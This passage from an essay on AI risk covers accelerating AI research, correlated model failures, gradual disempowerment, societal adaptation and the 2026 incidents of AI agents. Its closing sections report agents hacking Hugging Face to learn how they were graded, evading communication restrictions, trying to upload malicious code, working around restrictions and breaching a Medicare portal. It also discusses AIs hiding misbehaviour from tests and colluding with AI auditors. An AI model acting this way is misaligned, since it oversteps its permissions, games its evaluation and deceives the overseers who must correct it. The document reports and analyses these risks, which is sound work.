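Training time could also slow progress, since each new generation of AI may take months to train. Davidson and Houlden tested this in a version of the model where developers use some of their software improvements to shorten training runs. The estimated chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year hardly changed.

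METR's findings also provide some evidence on whether computing power for experiments limits progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that progress roughly doubled in speed after research labor increased, even though computing power wasn't growing any faster than before. If computing power were already a strict limit, the extra labor should have made little difference. Computing power could still become a strict limit as labor continues to grow. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers with fixed hardware would never discover them.

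*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence against the objection, but the material Anthropic redacted included the analysis of bottlenecks.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but he is less sure what would follow and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Mowshowitz is more alarmed and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors, less than a year away. They disagree mainly about whether this feedback loop will keep getting stronger, which a year of faster progress can't settle. Even if the loop doesn't keep getting stronger, Davidson expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks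 is already more than society can handle.

### Test tasks and real research

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The best public models have reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Benchmark results can rise quickly while AI remains poor at parts of research that are hard to score.

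A constant doubling time, even a short one, means steady exponential growth. Progress on this measure would be accelerating only if the doubling time kept getting shorter.

OpenAI's figures come from the work its researchers give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their performance varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

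Public models complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents complete slightly less than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. This gap probably exists partly because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and developers can train AI on huge numbers of problems like that. A research task may instead depend on an unfamiliar codebase, or on a colleague's unstated idea of what would be useful.

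METR also tested models on tasks that require more judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company that automated all its coding but still relied on people to choose research directions would be far from having the fully automated researcher in Davidson and Houlden's model.

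Still, OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. Its researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so some of the rise could come from choosing more suitable ones. But they may also have been giving the agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sets a goal of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also says overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of agent activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

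### How far ahead the leader is

METR measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, but a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far ahead of its competitors a company is. A company can speed up sharply and still be behind its competitors, or level with them if they are speeding up too. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from early 2026, estimated that AI was making research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

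METR suggests two explanations, besides Anthropic improving faster than its rivals, for the gap between its estimates of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent improvement look larger than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The 1.4 also includes Anthropic's models, so it doesn't measure how fast the other developers are improving.

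Even under generous assumptions, Anthropic is far from a decisive lead. If it started level with its rivals and kept progressing at 1.9 times the old pace while they stayed at the old pace, its lead would grow each year by 0.9 years of old-pace progress. A three-year lead would therefore take more than three years to build. Rivals would have that time to copy its methods, and they have recently matched released models within months.

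A software intelligence explosion would make the same lead worth much more. At 1.9 times the old pace, a company six months ahead of its rivals leads by about 11 months of progress at the old pace. If ten years of progress fit into one, those six months would be worth five years. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the probability of such a pace is about 20%. A rival whose own AI was improving just as quickly might also copy the leader much sooner.

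The public can't see the most important part of the leading developer's advantage. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic knows something useful that at least some rivals don't, and a leak could help them catch up. Rivals are known to have matched only Anthropic's released models, and its best internal models may be further ahead.

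The accumulative route to catastrophe requires wide use of AI rather than a lead by one system. An agent that completes half of its tasks can still replace a lot of labor if somebody checks the results, and it can do so long before AI research is fully automated. The programmers who refused to join METR's experiment are a small sign of how quickly people come to depend on such tools, though preferring to work with AI is very different from being unable to work without it.

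Even if progress settles at two or three times its old pace, businesses and governments will have less time to learn how one generation of AI fails before they replace it with the next.

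## Whether small harms add up or are absorbed

Most software failures do no lasting damage. A bank reverses a mistaken payment, an airline rebooks its passengers, and an editor corrects a false story. In the accumulative scenario, repairs like these no longer keep up with the failures.

Partial repair can be enough to keep small harms from piling up without limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes 10 units of damage every year and that people repair half of all outstanding damage each year. The total climbs, then levels off at 20 units, where repair removes as much as AI adds. If people repaired only a tenth each year, the total would level off at 100. Steady small harms pile up without limit only if repair stops altogether or the damage itself hinders repair. That could happen if many systems fail at once, or if each failure causes others.

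### Independent failures and shared flaws

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 AI deployments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing seriously in a given year. They might fail independently, or they might all run the same model and fail together because of a single flaw in it.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99.99% |
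| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail in the same year | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |

The average is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure the danger. Experience could also mislead people by making the deployments with the shared flaw look safer, when they are more dangerous. Over ten years, they would have a 99.9% chance of a perfect record, while the independent ones would almost certainly have had several failures.

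Technicians and spare systems can cope if one of 10,000 deployments fails each year, because the other 9,999 are still working. Technicians and spares are much less useful if all 10,000 fail on the same morning.

Shared flaws make the two routes harder to tell apart, since 10,000 copies of one model can fail like a single system even if a different customer installed each one. But unlike copies with a shared goal, copies that share only a flaw won't resist when people switch them off and replace them.

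Real deployments fall somewhere between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula to show how much partial correlation matters. Let N be the number of systems, σ² the variance of one system's errors, and ρ the average correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

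Adding systems shrinks the term divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. A large enough group therefore cancels out nearly all of its members' errors when ρ is zero, but if ρ is above zero, some error remains however large the group gets.

For copies of one model, ρ can be high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had copies of the same model answer forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of about 0.68 across four families of models. Ten such copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, a million copies would be equivalent to less than 1.5.

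### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying models from different companies protects customers only if those models fail on different problems, and often they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is to be expected, since a good test includes wrong answers that tempt people too. But more accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

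A customer may not know which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the others outvoted it too often.

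Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Based on the correlations between pairs, all 67 would be expected to miss the same problem about 2.3% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would count as a problem that every model missed. Still, if the pattern holds, a company that checked its suppliers in pairs would underestimate the chance of all of them failing at once.

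Some studies make models look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three people independently give a candidate a 20% chance and the candidate wins, their errors are identical even though none of them reasoned badly.

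In hiring, a shared judgment can harm someone even if each decision looks reasonable. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people independently, the chance of rejection by all 20 would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some were presumably unqualified, and careful human recruiters would have rejected them too. But applying elsewhere no longer helps a qualified applicant whom the models misjudge.

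All these results come from tests and simulations. In practice, a hospital and a bank give the same model different instructions and data, and their staff may catch different mistakes. These differences should make failures less correlated than test answers are. But both may depend on the same cloud provider, which a test of the models wouldn't reveal.

### When agreement absorbs a shock

Correlated behavior isn't always harmful. If an asset is worth $120 and sells for $100, traders who all notice this and buy will quickly correct the price.

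Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They began with traders who bought and sold at random and replaced more and more of them with AI agents. The more AI agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, so the agents were absorbing the shocks.

Then every agent received eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. All three models had moved the price in the right direction every time with neutral comments, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 now did so only 42% of the time.

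The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured obedience. In a real market, traders would have read different things, and some would have profited by betting against the crowd. The experiment shows how much damage misinformation can do if it reaches every trader, but not how likely it is to reach them all.

More worryingly, when seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios, the more capable ones behaved more alike in ways that the gap between price and value didn't explain. A company that upgrades to a better model may therefore reduce its own mistakes while making the whole market more likely to go wrong at once. Seven models are a small sample, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger one.

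### How slow erosion ends in sudden collapse

Failures can happen together without a shared flaw if one failure causes the next. If each failure causes g others on average, a cascade has an average of 1 ÷ (1 − g) failures, as in the earlier discussion of tipping points. Suppose g starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 a year as companies connect more of their systems. The average cascade grows from 2 failures to 4 by year 25, 10 by year 40 and 100 by year 49. In year 50, g reaches 1, and a cascade may then continue until somebody stops it or nothing is left to fail.

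Even after g has passed 1, most failures may die out on their own. If the number of further failures each failure causes varies at random around an average of 1.1 (a Poisson distribution), about 82% of initial failures die out, and there is a 56% chance that three in a row will. A society could therefore pass its tipping point, handle several incidents without much trouble, and conclude that it was resilient.

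The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 was a fast cascade. The Dow Jones index of American shares was down about 9% at its lowest point, with most of the fall coming within minutes, and it recovered most of the loss that afternoon. US regulators traced the fall to a large automated sell order at a time when investors were already nervous and other trading programs were reacting to the falling price and to one another. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading of one futures contract. The programs were much simpler than today's AI. The crash shows that automated systems can amplify a disturbance faster than people can react, and that a simple safeguard can stop them if it is set up in advance.

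The 2008 financial crisis took much longer to build up. Vredenburgh attributes it to decades of deregulation during which banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another bank, so individual shortfalls didn't lead to stricter rules.

Suppose ten banks each hold 10 in reserve and lend freely to one another. If one loses 30, the others can easily cover it. They can still cover it when each holds only 4, because together they have 40, and an outsider would see no difference. When each holds 2.9, the same loss is more than all ten can cover. The lending hid the decline in reserves by absorbing every small shock. Harms can therefore seem to be absorbed for years while the danger grows.

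AI could hide fragility in a similar way. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system fails for an hour and staff schedule by hand. The failure looks harmless. Another one a year later may look just as harmless, even though fewer staff remember how to schedule by hand. Staff discover how much they depend on the system only when it fails for a week.

The 2008 financial crisis is good evidence that gradual erosion can end in sudden collapse. But governments rescued banks and the world economy eventually recovered, so the crisis is not evidence that such a collapse would be permanent.

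### Seven outages in one week

In November 2026, several large organizations suffered technical failures within days of one another. The table is based on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | A server upgrade went wrong because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
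| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, grounding US flights for over four hours | A malfunction |
| November 16 | United Airlines' systems | None reported |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase's payments | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott's website and app sign-ins | A technical issue |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance, later linked to security patches |

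The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI didn't cause its outage. In a separate incident that month, someone broke into an unclassified CIA system.

It is hard to say whether seven outages in a week need a common explanation. If outages of this size normally happened independently and once a week, a week with seven would occur about once in 230 years on average. If they normally happened three times a week, it would occur more than once a year. The count is also made less reliable by news coverage, because reporters had more reason to cover a problem with a hotel's app after Microsoft's failure and the grounding of flights.

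AI did contribute indirectly to at least one of the outages. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organizations rushed to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems failed to come back online after this patching. Delaying a patch is also risky. Google reported that hackers were using AI to study security patches and exploit the flaws they reveal. When AI finds a flaw in widely used software, thousands of organizations may have to change their systems in the same few weeks, and a faulty patch could break many of them at once.

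Society appears to have absorbed this week of failures. Flights resumed the same day, though airlines took longer to catch up, and JPMorgan Chase fixed its bug. The news reports don't show whether the organizations have become less able to handle the next outage, which matters more for the accumulative route.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any outages, so evidence about it has to come from elsewhere. Employment is an obvious place to look, because much of people's economic influence comes from their work.

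*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had widened steadily since August 2025, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

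Companies were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. This kind of loss can add up without any layoffs. If 5% of the workers in an occupation left every year and nobody replaced them, the occupation would shrink by 40% in ten years.

Other studies differ on how much AI is responsible. In October 2026, the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to the news site Head Topics, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

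Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US survey data for June to August 2026. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

The two American studies may both be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a hotel job instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. The labor market has then absorbed the loss, though the graduate may earn less and learn less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also acknowledge that the gap in their payroll study shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the pattern is weaker in national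 surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

None of these studies measures political or economic influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence when companies and governments stop needing them. An economy with no widespread job losses still needs nearly all its workers, so even the 19% gap is at most a very early stage of that process.

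### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* looked for a loss of influence in individual conversations. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for cases in which Claude could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

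The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for instance when the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message drafted by Claude and regretting it. The last two figures are probably underestimates, because people don't usually return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

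A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The effect on society depends on how those conversations are spread among users. If every conversation carried an independent 0.048% chance that the user would adopt a distorted belief, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about a 38% chance of adopting at least one that year. If the cases are instead concentrated among a few vulnerable users, those users will have many and most people will never have one. The study rated conversations separately, so its results don't show which is true. It did find that problems were more common when users were vulnerable or emotionally attached to the chatbot, which suggests at least some concentration.

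The effect on public opinion also depends on whether the distortions point in the same direction. The chatbot mostly distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought. Two neighbors with opposite suspicions could each become more certain. Their errors would partly cancel in an opinion poll, but the neighbors would find it harder to agree. A chatbot that pushed everyone toward the same view would move public opinion much more, but the study offers little evidence that this one did so.

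Ordinary commercial pressure may not correct the problem. Users gave the potentially disempowering conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its models to please users could make it worse. Such conversations also seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the increase may only reflect a change in who gave feedback.

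### From disruption to permanent loss

No study has yet traced accumulated harms from AI to an irreversible loss. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that evidence of disruption isn't enough to establish one. A failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and recovery has to fail, and each step needs its own evidence. Correlated errors make it more plausible that failures would spread, but they are little evidence that recovery would fail, since a company can replace a faulty model once it discovers the flaw.

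To establish a gradual loss of control, someone would instead have to show that people had handed important decisions to AI, had lost real influence as a result, and could no longer regain it. The employment and conversation studies bear on the early part of this process. Neither tested whether an employer could go back to hiring people, or whether a user who relied on Claude for every decision could stop.

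Research on how AI systems affect one another is even less advanced. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents in an electricity market could follow one another and make prices unstable, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. These are scenarios rather than measurements, and the paper describes research on such risks as only beginning.

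The lack of evidence for permanent harm is only mildly reassuring. People have used language models widely for about four years, while according to Vredenburgh, the banks ran down their reserves for decades before 2008. If language models were causing harm that built up that slowly, there would be little evidence of it so far.

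## Whether warnings would come and be acted on

While the banks were running down their reserves, regulators still had time to stop them. Damage that builds slowly leaves time to respond, and a system able to cause a catastrophe alone might cause smaller accidents first. An optimist can therefore accept that AI could be harmful and still believe that people will notice trouble and deal with it before it becomes irreversible.

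### The case that society adapts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case for this kind of optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades, and expect people to stay in control of the technology.

Inventing a method, turning it into products and reorganizing work around those products are separate steps, and each has its own limit on how quickly it can happen. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when about 40% of American adults used it, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5%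 of work hours.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A tool from the health software company Epic predicted sepsis accurately in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Organizations therefore try AI on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

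Carelessness can also be bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was known for its caution and came out ahead. Cruise took more risks, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

Society also doesn't need to prevent every harm if it can recover from the ones that happen. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recall that 15-year-olds were once able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The remedy was for companies to pay people to report flaws, automate their testing and get better at patching, not to restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years. They became standard tools for defenders, who have better access than attackers to the systems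 being tested.

If all this is right, both routes to catastrophe are much less likely. A dangerous system would fail at something small before anyone trusted it with something large, and institutions would have decades to repair any gradual damage. Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the loss of social trust more important than an AI takeover, but unlikely to be existential. They note that Kasirzadeh's accumulative account still relies heavily on cyberattackers, whereas they worry about the ordinary pursuit of profit.

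### How well the case fits 2026

The economic predictions have held up fairly well. The writer Derek Thompson, to whom Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026, disputes their view of AI's dangers but accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow. He pointed to US unemployment below 5% and average economic growth. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen later found no widespread job losses, though it found the gap among young workers.

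Some professions have taken up AI quickly. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day. On average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, though people are poor judges of such savings. People also don't always use the AI available to them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

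Their boldest prediction about capabilities is in more doubt. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson compared the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The tie could mean that both groups have reached the limit, or that AI is still improving and will overtake people. Results from the next year or two should show which.

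The guide acknowledges that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) likewise said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity. He and his colleagues don't think it has arrived. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is well short of recursive self-improvement but is a step toward the condition that Narayanan and Kapoor say would make them more likely to be wrong.

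Critics doubt that the calm so far is informative. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI safely without aligning it.

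Even if AI spreads slowly, that protects people only from harms that require it to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. Neither does a developer running a new model on its own computers, since it needs no customers and has only its own workplace to reorganize. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training and evaluation, before any customer was involved, although the guide says that risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed.

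Resilience also takes work that governments have mostly not done. Narayanan and Kapoor call the policy response underwhelming. They say schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that the US government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as auditing. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Their case is therefore partly a recommendation, and whether society adapts depends on somebody following it.

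### One powerful system might give little warning

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. But an AI, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

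How many warnings people get depends partly on whether AIs start misbehaving before they learn to hide it. Clarke and Martin think companies will deploy systems as soon as they are profitable, probably before those systems can foresee that an accident would get them shut down, so there would be plenty of early accidents. There might be no such warnings if AIs could plan far ahead from the beginning. In Christiano's story, a factory AI colludes with its AI auditors to commit fraud. If these AIs could plan far ahead, they would realize that somebody would eventually discover the fraud, and they would wait instead, so there would be no fraud to warn people.

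How people respond to early accidents also affects how many come later. If developers correct each bad behavior only where they find it, training may teach a model to misbehave where nobody looks.

A fall in reported incidents would therefore be hard to interpret. Suppose agents seriously misbehave 1,000 times in one year and developers catch half the cases, producing 500 reports. The next year's agents misbehave twice as often but hide it better, so developers catch only 10% of the 2,000 cases and reports fall by 60%, to 200.

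### Many signs but no alarm

If a catastrophe builds up through many ordinary deployments, people may fail to act even when signs of harm are everywhere. Li and colleagues give three reasons. First, gradual harms lack a striking event that draws attention. Second, their cause is hard to establish, since a person who grows more isolated while using an AI assistant may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Third, measuring these harms requires deciding what to track, for how long and compared with what, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

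Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show the difficulty of identifying what caused a harm. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers immediately. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. So the best evidence that society adapts comes from harms with an obvious cause, while many harms on the accumulative route are more like those of social media.

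Vredenburgh explains why even a cautious government might fail to act. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. But it is unclear whether the principle applies to each decision separately or to all of them together. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems that each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator that blocked only systems with a risk above 1% would approve every one and accept a total risk of about 63%.

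Some people hope that a serious accident would shock governments into banning dangerous AI, as nuclear accidents turned the public against nuclear power. Vredenburgh thinks this could work against a decisive risk but is less likely to work against some accumulative ones. A system that is losing resilience, as the banks were before 2008, may have no serious accident until it reaches its tipping point, so the first accident big enough to change the law could be the catastrophe itself.

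Relying on accidents is a poor strategy in any case. The accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not so bad that humanity couldn't recover. A regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would also be using the accident's victims as a means to protect everyone else.

### Whether a gradual problem can wait

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that work on gradual disempowerment can be left for later because people can deal with the problem when it appears. By the time an AI takeover or a coup became obvious, it might be too late, and powerful opponents would resist any response. A gradual loss of influence would have no such opponents. People would understand it much better once it had begun, they could use advanced AI to help fix it, and if everyone was losing out, everyone would have a reason to act.

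The post also argues that the kind of AI this problem requires, slightly misaligned but not hostile, probably wouldn't last. Millions of AIs could spend years working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would probably keep making their successors better aligned. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

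Kulveit and colleagues' account implies that waiting would make the problem harder to fix. People would respond by voting, striking, spending their money differently or organizing a campaign, and each of these becomes less effective as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture.

The disagreement is largely about which changes faster, the strength of the evidence or people's ability to act on it. Suppose the evidence takes ten years to persuade a majority, and the majority can force a change only if people still have at least half of their present influence. If people lose 4% of their present influence each year, they will have 60% left and can act. If they lose 6%, they will have 40% left, and the evidence will have come too late. Nobody has estimated either rate, but waiting makes sense only if the evidence strengthens quickly or people lose influence slowly.

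The post also tries to make the best case for the other side, which its author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete, and most customers prefer AIs that play down long-term dangers. Some people use more truthful AIs and publicly warn the rest. The warnings are accurate, but the rest take them as an attack on their status and ignore rigorous studies. The people who worry most start fewer AI companies, so they control less and less of the economy.

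### What small disasters do

Clarke and Martin point out that warning shots, limited accidents that reveal a danger early, lower the risk of a larger disaster by teaching people what can go wrong. But these accidents can also destroy infrastructure and weaken trust in institutions, leaving society less able to coordinate when the larger danger comes. Clarke and Martin's examples include AI advisers that mislead politicians, surveillance systems that fail catastrophically and autonomous weapons that malfunction.

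An accident probably does more good than harm if its cause is clear and its damage is easy to repair. The flash crash of 2010 met both conditions, and regulators responded with new limits on trading. The harm from a year of convincing fake videos would have no clear cause and would be hard to repair, because people might learn only to distrust everything they see, including genuine warnings.

Society must also be able to withstand the response to a warning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that containing a runaway AI might mean restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure, which would itself do harm. It recommends preparing society to survive such a shutdown and preserving the physical and institutional conditions that make containment possible. If hospitals and payment systems can't work without AI, a government might hesitate to switch it off even after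 a clear warning. The ordinary deployments that matter on the accumulative route could therefore make it harder to act on a warning about one dangerous system.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 partly test these arguments, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorized actions. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes other OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by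 US government agencies, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Warnings were plentiful. In September, OpenAI published six incidents, its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, *Fortune* counted 19 published cases. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may prove trivial, but the public had seen only a tiny fraction of them.

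The agents in the Hugging Face case were trying to get better grades rather than gain power, and people found out what they had done. This is evidence that today's systems still make mistakes that people can notice. It is much weaker evidence that people would notice such an attack by a system capable of hiding it.

The warnings were slow to reach the people affected. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Detecting and reporting it took two months, which the police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*. The direct damage was small in both cases. But if AI research sped up tenfold, a three-month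 delay would cover two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis of alignment. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, replied that the agents that entered government databases don't appear to have been forbidden to do so, which would make the incidents a failure by the company. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on a model's behavior rather than on how managers designed its environment may end up building the company's defense. People will learn little from an accident if they misunderstand its cause. Both explanations could be true here, since a company can give a badly aligned agent too much freedom.

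### Which problems the responses addressed

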